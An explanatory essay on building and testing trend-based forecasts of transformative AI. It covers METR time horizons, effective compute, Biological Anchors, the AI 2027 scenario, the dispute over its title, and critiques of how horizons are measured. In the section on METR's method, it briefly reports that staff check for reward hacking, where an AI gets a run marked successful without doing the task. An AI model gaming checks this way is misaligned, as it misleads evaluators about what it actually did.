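# How to test and revise forecasts of transformative AI based on extrapolated trends

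## What a trend-based forecast of transformative AI consists of

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. To make a trend-based forecast of when it will arrive, a forecaster picks a measurable quantity that has grown along with AI progress, extends its growth into the future, and finds the date when it would reach some level that matters.

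Every trend-based forecast has an *indicator*, a *fitted curve* and a *threshold*. The indicator is the quantity whose trend the forecaster extends, such as a benchmark score, the length of task an AI can complete, or a company's revenue. The fitted curve runs through the indicator's past values and continues beyond them. The threshold is the indicator value at which the forecaster expects the predicted event to occur. Some forecasts add a *feedback*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so the curve steepens over time.

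*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, uses close to the simplest version of the method. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the task length AI models can handle, plotted against their release dates. It then extends the line to a skilled human's workday (8 hours), workweek (40), workmonth (167) and workyear (2,000), and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues.

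### The event, and what forecasters put in its place

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition specifies the AI's effects but not what kind of system it is. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the host suggested to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that this might make the idea too vague to work with. She answered that the definition isolates what people care about, and that she and her colleagues had more specific pictures in mind when they thought about strategy. One example was a cluster of similar deep learning models that together automate enough tasks to accelerate economic growth on the scale of those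 revolutions.

It is hard for a forecaster to tell when transformative AI has arrived. To help with this, Karnofsky added a second definition, which any one of three things would meet: AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that transforms the world; AI that could do the jobs behind most full-time employment or most wages, at about the cost of human workers; or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition. He still called the result "far from precise". Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), reported that most people who encountered the original definition misunderstood it.

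The world's use of AI also lags behind what AI can do. For this reason, the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates capability, deployment and societal transformation. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Much of the apparent disagreement about timing is about which event to date, though Sarma and colleagues add that people still disagree plenty about timing once they agree on the definition.

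So forecasters usually predict a narrower event instead. A prominent example is the *Automated Coder*, a milestone used by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. An AI qualifies when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice is hypothetical, but it concerns one company and one kind of work, so the milestone is much easier to date than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters must then also explain how a company no longer needing human programmers would lead to such a change.

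### Time horizon, effective compute and coding uplift

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The tasks took skilled humans from 1 second to 30 hours, and included picking out a shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds) and speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom GPU code (8 hours). On these tasks, GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter. METR estimates each horizon from a curve that relates a model's success rate to human task length.

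A two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't cover every kind of work.

*Effective compute* is a single number that combines growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) with improvements in algorithms, which let models reach the same capability with less compute. If a developer uses 10 times as much training compute as before, and new algorithms need a quarter as much compute as the old ones to reach any given level of capability, effective compute rises 40-fold. The definition depends on a measure of capability, which is needed to tell when two models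 have reached the same level.

*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that the uplift at AI companies was about 2. His evidence included a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and an internal Anthropic survey in which staff estimates averaged 4.

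### The basic calculation

The simplest curve is an exponential, which means that the indicator doubles in equal intervals of time. That interval is the *doubling time*. If the indicator stands at some value today, then after *t* years it stands at that value × 2^(*t* / doubling time). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for *t* gives

**years to arrival = doubling time × log2(threshold / present value)**

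The logarithm counts how many doublings lie between today's value and the threshold. For example, a hypothetical indicator that stands at 10 must double six times to reach a threshold of 640, which is 64 times its present value. If it doubles every six months, that takes three years.

The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold. If the doubling time is nine months rather than six, the answer goes from three years to four and a half. If the threshold is twice as high, that adds one doubling, or six months. For the same reason, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the time-horizon results, could claim that arrival would shift by only about two years even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about two years at METR's doubling time of about seven months.

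The AI Futures Project uses the same formula in a simple model of coding uplift, but assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 for the Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. Subtracting 1 gives a present value of 1 and a threshold of 19, which are about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, apart. Without the subtraction, the same inputs would give 17 months.

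A forecaster who has fitted a line should take the "present value" from that line, because the newest model may lie above or below it. If the formula starts from o3's 110 minutes and uses the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured, it puts a horizon of 167 hours near the end of 2028. Their central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because o3 lay above the fitted trend.

### Adding a feedback

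The formula assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. But if AI speeds up AI research, each doubling can arrive sooner than the last, a pattern called *superexponential* growth.

The invented indicator needed six doublings of six months each, or 36 months in total. If the first doubling still takes six months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the six doublings take about 28 months. The difference gets much larger with further doublings, because their total time stays below 60 months however many there are. On paper, the indicator therefore passes every finite value within five years. No real quantity can do that, so a forecaster who uses such a curve needs to explain what eventually slows the growth.

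In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) expressed the feedback as an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, including the time experiments take to run. The multiplier does not apply to growth in computing power. They estimated that algorithms made up about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by roughly 25%. They also expected diminishing returns, since even with a multiplier of 100, researchers would run into the same limits that otherwise take years of work to reach, only sooner.

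A curve can steepen for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. If so, the horizon trend must at some point grow faster than any exponential, even without that speedup.

### Dates as probabilities

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so a serious forecast is a *distribution* that spreads probability over many possible dates. The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, with the other 50% covering later dates and the possibility that it never happens.

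Suppose the forecaster in the invented example thinks doubling times of 4, 6 and 12 months are equally likely. The event then arrives in two, three or six years, so the median is three years and the average is three years and eight months. If progress instead stops for good in the slowest case, the median is still three years, but the average no longer exists. This is one reason forecasters quote medians. It is also a reason not to read a median as "the predicted year", since there is a one-in-three chance that the event comes three years after the median in the first version, or never comes in the second.

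Real forecasts use the same method with more inputs and a computer. Kwa and colleagues randomly perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of noise they studied, to see how the forecast date for a one-month horizon changed. The resulting spread of dates reflects only the uncertainty they included. It leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger part of their uncertainty.

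Forecasters therefore often adjust their model's output. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he thought was overconfident and lowered to 60%. A distribution can also be conditional. Since August 2026, the Project has forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowing the industry down would not by itself prove the forecast wrong.

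### Three forecasts

**Biological Anchors (2020).** Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, released with a quantitative model, asked how much computation it would take to train an AI to do the hardest things humans do, and when someone could afford it. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that her estimates were "very much in flux". The indicator is the effective compute that a developer can buy for one training run, which grows as hardware gets cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets rise. The threshold is based on biology. In the versions that contribute most to the result, it is the compute needed to train a model about ten times the size of a human brain, which would have cost around a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices. Cotra spread her probability over several such "anchors" and, according to Epoch AI's summary, reserved 10% for the possibility that all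 of them were far too low. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives her results as a chance of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

**Extrapolations of METR's time horizon (from March 2025).** Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extended that trend to one month of human work, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might learn the context of a job as a person does. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The curve is a plain exponential with no feedback. Others have since extended the same trend to other thresholds. METR published revised measurements in January 2026, with doubling times between 89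 and 196 days depending on the starting year.

**AI 2027** (April 2025) is a scenario that Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. For 2025 and 2026, the forecast relies heavily on straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the main driver is AI speeding up AI research. Early that year, AI triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and over the following months the company's systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 describes this course as roughly its writers' median guess and allows that events could run about five times slower or faster. The AI Futures Project has kept revising its forecasts, and its August 2026 model can estimate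 the date of the Automated Coder from time horizons, coding uplift or revenue.

### Why such forecasts are hard to test

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days can check those forecasts by counting how many of the days were wet. Forecasts of transformative AI can't be checked this way, because it will arrive once or not at all, and it hasn't arrived yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and they add that an unprecedented event offers little basis for historical analogy. Waiting won't help much soon either, because all three forecasts put most of their probability after October 2026, so the absence of transformative AI up to now is almost no evidence for one over another.

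Critics can still test the parts of a forecast and its intermediate predictions. They can ask whether the indicator measures what it should and whether the threshold is related to the event. They can check the curve more directly, by comparing it with data that were not used to fit it. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits its trend only to models released before a chosen break and compares the line with later models, though it notes that a good match cannot validate the trend's future path. A forecast may also include *milestones*, observable events or values that it predicts for stated dates along the way. AI 2027 has many. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI assistance by early 2026, which readers can now compare with what real AI companies report.

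## Separating claims about mechanism from claims about timing

Suppose no real AI company had seen the 50% speedup that AI 2027 predicted for OpenBrain in early 2026. AI assistance might do little for research, or it might have the effect the scenario describes, but two years later. These explanations call for very different revisions, and a forecaster can tell them apart only by separating claims about mechanism from claims about timing.

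A *mechanism claim* is about what causes what, and in which order. It could be true whether events happen quickly or slowly. A *timing claim* is about when something happens or how fast a quantity grows. Most sentences in a scenario mix the two.

### Writing the list of claims

To tell whether a claim is about mechanism or timing, a forecaster can imagine the same events taking twice as long. "Coding AI speeds up AI research" would still be true, so it is a mechanism claim, while "A company automates coding in early 2027" would be false, so it is a timing claim. If only part of a claim would still be true, the forecaster should split it.

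In *AI 2027*, AI assistance makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. This forecast combines a cause, a date and a size. The size can be tested separately from the date because the scenario ties it to a particular kind of AI, which solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at even simple long tasks. A later system, Agent-2, is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, and it triples the pace of algorithmic progress. When AI with either set of abilities appears, whether in 2027 or 2032, readers can check whether it produces the predicted speedup.

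Here is a list for the core of AI 2027:

| Claim | Kind | What would be seen if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents get good at coding before other long tasks, because companies train them to help with AI research | Mechanism | Agents handle other long tasks dependably while they still struggle with coding |
| Better coding AI speeds up algorithmic progress | Mechanism | AI does most of the coding, but algorithms improve no faster than before |
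| An AI with Agent-2's abilities triples the pace of algorithmic progress | Mechanism, with a size | Such an AI is in use, and the speedup stays far below 3 |
| The speedup feeds on itself | Mechanism | Successive gains in software take longer and longer, even with AIs doing the research |
| Compute, algorithms and benchmark scores follow straight trend lines through 2026 | Timing | The growth rates change before the end of 2026 |
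| The speedup is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027 | Timing | It reaches those values much earlier or later |
| Going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year | Both | Coding has been automated for several years and superintelligence has not followed |

The last column needs the most care. "It hasn't happened yet" doesn't count against a mechanism claim, so its entry has to describe a world where the cause is present and the effect is missing. If nobody can describe such a world, the claim is too vague to test.

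The claim that the speedup reinforces itself needs to be more precise, since many technologies help a little with their own improvement. Eli Lifland gave a more precise version when he explained the AI Futures Project's newer model on Daniel Filan's podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the simplest case, a company has fixed computing power and improves only its software. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency gives it AIs that are better at research, which multiplies its research effort. But discoveries also get harder, so each tenfold gain requires more research than the last. Progress accelerates if research effort grows by a larger factor than the amount of research required.

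Suppose each tenfold gain multiplies research effort by 100 and the research needed for the next gain by 30. Each gain then takes about a third as long as the one before. If each gain multiplies effort by only 10, each takes three times as long as the one before, and the feedback dies out. The comparison involves no dates, so its result is the same whether progress is fast or slow.

### Tests that do not depend on speed

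AI 2027 predicts a superhuman coder first, then a superhuman AI researcher, and later superintelligence. Part of this order is true by definition, because a superhuman AI researcher must also be superhuman at coding and so can't arrive before the superhuman coder. A test of the prediction has to compare abilities that could arrive in either order, such as coding and *research taste* (skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results). In the scenario, Agent-2 is close to the best humans at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company.

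In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Human programmers were still needed at the time. If the result holds for research in general, research taste has arrived earlier relative to coding than the scenario expected. Halstead took it as a sign that human-level coding was closer than he had thought. Both readings are possible and the results were still unpublished, so this is weak evidence against the predicted order. Because the same result can be read either way, forecasters should write down in advance what they would count as a violation of that order.

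If coding AI speeds up research, gains on coding benchmarks should come with gains in uplift, and later with faster algorithmic progress. In an early grading of AI 2027 by the AI Futures Project, the revenue of leading AI companies was about 80% of the prediction, but uplift was only 17%. The Project later attributed part of the gap to having lowered its estimate of the starting uplift. Even so, the mismatch means revenue can't substitute for uplift as evidence that AI is accelerating research.

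Indicators that rise together are weaker evidence for the feedback claim than they seem. A large increase in computing power would raise benchmark scores, revenue and uplift together, even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement. To support the feedback claim, a forecaster needs to find more algorithmic progress than the extra computing power and staff would have produced alone.

Lifland expects the growth of training compute and research staff to slow within a few years if AI hasn't automated much work by then, because companies can't keep expanding at the present rate. He therefore expects AI progress to slow too. If capabilities kept improving at their old pace long after growth in both inputs had slowed, and AI had not taken over the research, something would be wrong with his account of what drives progress.

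Comparing companies at a single date allows a similar test without the wait. AI 2027 gives China about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026 and puts its leading company about six months behind OpenBrain. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still thought 12% was reasonable. It cited an analysis that put the real gap at about four months, but suspected the true gap was larger. We would expect a lag if compute matters. But companies that are behind can learn from the leaders' methods, so the size of the lag is only weak evidence of how far they would get with the same compute without that help.

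### Plotting capability against effective compute

Most charts of AI progress put time on the horizontal axis. The AI Futures Project instead uses effective compute on a log scale, so each step along the axis is a tenfold increase, however long it takes.

Suppose an indicator doubles twice for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold each year. The indicator then doubles every six months. If a chip shortage slows the growth of effective compute to tenfold every two years, the indicator doubles only once a year, so its trend over time bends while its trend against effective compute stays straight. The forecaster overestimated how fast effective compute would grow but correctly estimated its effect on the indicator.

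This splits the question "when?" into two parts:

**years to arrival = tenfold increases still needed / tenfold increases per year**

If a capability threshold requires three more tenfold increases in effective compute, it is three years away when effective compute grows tenfold every year and six years away when that growth slows to tenfold every two years. A change in the trend of capability against effective compute would be more serious than this slowdown, because the same inputs would then produce more or less capability than before.

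The method removes only part of the timing question. A forecaster still needs to know when the inputs will arrive, and AI itself may speed up their arrival by improving algorithms.

Plotting capability against effective compute can also be circular, because effective compute includes algorithmic gains, which researchers infer from capability. In its August 2026 model, the AI Futures Project treats the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. Plotting that index against the model's effective compute would therefore produce a straight line whatever happened in the world. The plot is a test only if the vertical axis shows a different quantity, such as time horizon or uplift. The Project also acknowledged that it seems increasingly doubtful that one number for training compute can determine capability.

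### Which date did the forecast claim?

A forecast such as AI 2027 contains several dates for what looks like the same event. The *scenario date* is when the event happens in the story. The *modal year* is the most likely year. The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A model can also produce a date from a single run with every input set to its median, and that date may differ a lot from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs.

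The mode usually comes before the median in these forecasts, because an event can come decades late but only a few years early. For example, a forecaster in 2025 might give an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years and "never". The modal year is 2027, even though the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year, and the median falls in 2029.

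When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In the accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a median of 2033 for the superhuman coder alone.

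Several news outlets later reported that the forecast date had moved later. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed errors in their stories. According to the Project, the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that it had been confident about 2027. The Project also said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the output of a new model run on Lifland's median inputs, and presented that output as Kokotajlo's view.

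The complaint about mismatched dates is the stronger one. Comparing a mode of 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 suggests a slip of almost four years, but his median had moved by about two and a half. The complaint about confidence is less clear-cut. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has nearly the same headline as the Guardian's story, did say that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. The Project also accepted some of the blame for not displaying its old medians or new mode prominently. It contacted the publications, and one of its members reported in the comments under the clarification that only one publication had replied, to deny that anything was wrong.

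Comparing two forecasts can hide a slip if they predict different events, or exaggerate one if they report different statistics. Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder in April 2025, and 2032 for the Automated Coder in early 2026. Those dates are two years apart, but his forecast slipped by more than that on a like-for-like basis, because the superhuman coder is the harder milestone. It requires a company to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

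Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of the time between two events. Lifland told Filan that his medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The waits have long tails of very late outcomes, so their medians can't simply be added or subtracted. To test a forecast of how fast AI will advance after coding is automated, a reader should ask for the forecaster's estimate of that interval directly.

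### Dates that depend on a condition

Many forecasts apply only if certain things do or don't happen. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophes, no major supply chain disruptions, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. Yet they also gave an "all-things-considered" forecast meant to include influences such as geopolitics. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that there would be none, so its forecasts now assume that AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible".

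If a forecast is conditional on there being no slowdown, its technical claims no longer depend on guesses about politics. But the condition also gives the forecaster a new way to avoid being wrong. It may be unclear whether the condition has failed when a company delays a model by three months to fix a security problem, or when investors lose interest. Unless the forecaster has settled such cases beforehand, they can blame almost any late milestone on a slowdown that the forecast didn't cover. A usable conditional forecast therefore needs a written list of what counts as a slowdown, and a rule for whether a short pause cancels the forecast or only shifts its dates.

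Someone making plans also needs to know how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of the Automated Coder by some date if nobody slows AI down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out by then. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, so quoting only the 50% would overstate how likely the forecaster thinks the event is. Similarly, a change between one of the Project's older dates and its newer conditional ones may partly reflect the added condition, not only a change of mind about technology.

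### The dispute over the title "AI 2027"

After Kokotajlo publicly moved his dates back, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He repeated his earlier verdict that the scenario was fiction, not science, and argued that the United States had built its AI policy, and much of its economy, around an idea that never rested on sound analysis.

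The jibe about the date reflects a general objection. In a trend forecast, the growth rate is the theory, because without it the only claim left is that AI will keep improving until at some point it changes the world, which no observation could refute. On this view, a wrong date refutes the forecast, and a forecaster who then defends only the mechanism is no longer making a forecast.

This is right for a pure extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues extended a trend line to a one-month time horizon without a theory of why horizons grow. If AIs are nowhere near that level by the early 2030s, the forecast contains no separate claim about mechanism that could still be true.

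AI 2027 also claims that AI research will speed itself up. That claim could be wrong even if the scenario's dates for coding are right, or right even if every date is off by several years. Marcus objected that the future will very probably not unfold as described, which is true of any detailed scenario, including one in which little happens. Lifland told Filan that the team gave only about a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals it assigned to its fictional AIs.

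The scenario is honest in allowing for events to run about five times slower or faster, but this leaves little that a late date could contradict. The forecast's credibility then has to come from claims about mechanism that could turn out to be false and that were stated before the dates proved wrong.

The title of *AI 2027* made its date prominent. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began the project, but it moved to 2028 before publication. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about one outcome in five would be faster. His post appeared on launch day, but on a separate blog, and the scenario's own front page had no such explanation until 22 November 2025, when Kokotajlo,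 Alexander and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been the modal year. The scenario also called its course through 2027 "roughly our median guess", which may have meant the speed of the events rather than the year, though many readers would not have taken it that way.

Defenders of the choice compare it to planning a project. Someone may expect a job to take six months but write a four-month step-by-step plan, leaving two months for delays that nobody can name in advance. Unspecified delays are similarly hard to write into a convincing scenario. Lifland has defended using the modal year as long as the writers are open about it, but he has also accepted that pushing for a date between his median and Kokotajlo's would have been reasonable. He told Filan that the name made people focus on the timeline more than the team had expected.

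Marcus is right that the year mattered, because a government deciding what to do in the next few years needs a date. But the slip in the forecast doesn't support his own claim that AGI won't arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 after moving his median to 2030. By August 2026 his median was less than two and a half years away, close to the end of the term.

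### Where the separation fails

Superexponential growth ties the mechanism to the date. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, even before counting any speedup from AI doing research. He was very unsure what horizon a superhuman coder would need, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years of human work. Using 167 working hours a month and 2,000 a year, their median starting values give these waiting times:

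| Horizon needed | Doublings | If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months | If each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

The choice of threshold moves the date by more than five years if the doubling time is constant, but by only about 13 months if each doubling is shorter than the last. With shrinking doublings, the trend reaches every threshold within 45 months, by the end of 2028. A forecaster who accepts shrinking doublings but expects a date of 2035 would therefore have to change the initial doubling time or the rate at which doublings shrink.

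Peter Johnson, a critic who reran the code, found that the superexponential part of the model gave similar dates whether AIs started with a time horizon of four hours or 15 milliseconds. Lifland agreed that this was probably wrong. He said he would have given such steep growth a much lower probability if horizons had been that short, so the model in effect assumed the present horizon.

A weaker claim, that growth will be superexponential *eventually*, is compatible with almost any date. Lifland's main argument for it, which Kwa and colleagues also raised, is that AI's time horizon should eventually become infinite. He also expects that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes few new skills, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon, as long as it was longer than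 a human can manage in a lifetime. Even if Lifland is right, his argument doesn't establish how quickly doubling times would shrink. If each doubling took only 1% less time than the last, reaching the ten-year horizon would take about 68 months, barely less than with a constant doubling time.

Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well with a curve that shoots up in 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem for now. He originally chose the 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable, and later relied on his own judgements of how much harder longer tasks are, with some weight on past data. He also said that his belief in eventual superexponential growth isn't very sensitive to the data so far, which makes it hard to test at present.

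He did name one sign that doesn't involve dates. If AIs are acquiring general skill at long tasks, their success rate, which now falls sharply as tasks get longer, should fall more gently. He said this didn't seem to be happening yet. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is more bullish and judges that 50% time horizons are already well into superexponential progress. But a steeper trend over time wouldn't establish that AIs are acquiring this general skill, because faster growth in compute would produce the same trend.

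Evidence about timing can also bear on claims about mechanism when both depend on the same unknown. Lifland expects a fast path to superintelligence if the Automated Coder arrives early, because an early arrival would mean that AI needs relatively little compute and algorithmic progress to gain new abilities. If the Automated Coder arrives years later than forecast because AI needed more of these inputs than expected, a forecaster should also expect the later stages to take longer. There is much less reason to do so if the delay came only from a chip shortage that held back the inputs.

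## Checking that the indicator measures what it should

Lifland and Jurkovic's waiting times all start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. That figure is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took to do them and what kind of curve METR fitted. Any error in it carries over into the forecast. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", then argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know how METR derives a time horizon from a set of tasks.

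### How METR estimates a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt the tasks and times them, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. Because these people are new to the project they work on, METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job.

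Each AI then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR's staff check for *reward hacking*, in which the AI gets a run marked as a success without doing the task, and correct the scores where necessary.

Next, METR fits a success curve for each AI. If *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time in minutes, the curve is

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)**

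The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. At a given β, a more capable AI has a higher α. β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the α and β that best match the successes and failures, with less weight on tasks from large families of similar tasks. Setting *p* to one half makes the left-hand side zero, so

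**50% time horizon = 2^(α / β)**

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. Half-hour tasks are two doublings shorter, so its log-odds of success on them are 1.2, a 77% chance. On eight-hour tasks its chance is 23%. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the log-odds equal ln 4, or about 1.39. That is 2.3 doublings below two hours, or 24 minutes.

A smaller β moves the two horizons further apart. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The formula gives it a β of about 0.4, which means its success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. The 50% horizon is therefore imprecise, because a small change in the success rate moves it a long way.

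### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people had succeeded, so it had used an expert's estimate instead.

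The two statisticians replaced log2(*t*) with a curve that could rise at any rate but never fall, and used the same curve for all 26 AIs. A more elaborate version also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. To compare the methods, the statisticians split the tasks' 79 families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. On all 12 accuracy scores, both versions beat a straight-line fit that gave every AI the same β. That fit beat METR's usual method on 11 of the 12.

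The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Within the flat range, a task's length is a poor predictor of whether an AI can do it. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian don't use release dates in their fit, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially with release date. Their curves nearly coincide with the straight-line fit for the most capable AIs. The largest corrections are to AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the result matters most for trends fitted over many years. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023 and o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024.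 Most of that tenfold rise was in the range where the steps were easy. A forecaster can refit the trend without the models in that range and see how far the predicted date moves.

The paper also found that repeated runs of the same task add less information than they seem to. Under the straight-line fit, if runs were independent, an AI would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. To narrow the uncertainty about an AI's horizon, METR needs more tasks rather than more runs of the same ones.

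Nguyen and Fithian's model estimates both a time horizon and a unitless ability score for each AI. After rescaling, the ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the model's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where it is a poor record of task length.

This is a problem for thresholds, which forecasters state in hours. The longest tasks tested take people about 30 hours, so nobody has measured how human time relates to AI difficulty at 167 hours, let alone ten years. If difficulty rises little with task length in that range, horizons will shoot up, but if it rises steeply, their growth will slow even if ability improves at the same rate as before. Lifland argues that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes few new skills, so he is in effect predicting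 that difficulty rises more slowly as tasks get longer.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A higher score suggests that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Forecasters can still use the date on which a model first passes a threshold, because that date is the same on any scale that keeps the models in order. Extrapolation is harder to defend, because a trend that is straight on one scale will be curved on another. Forecasters who extend METR's line rely on its past record on one particular scale.

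### The tasks and the human times

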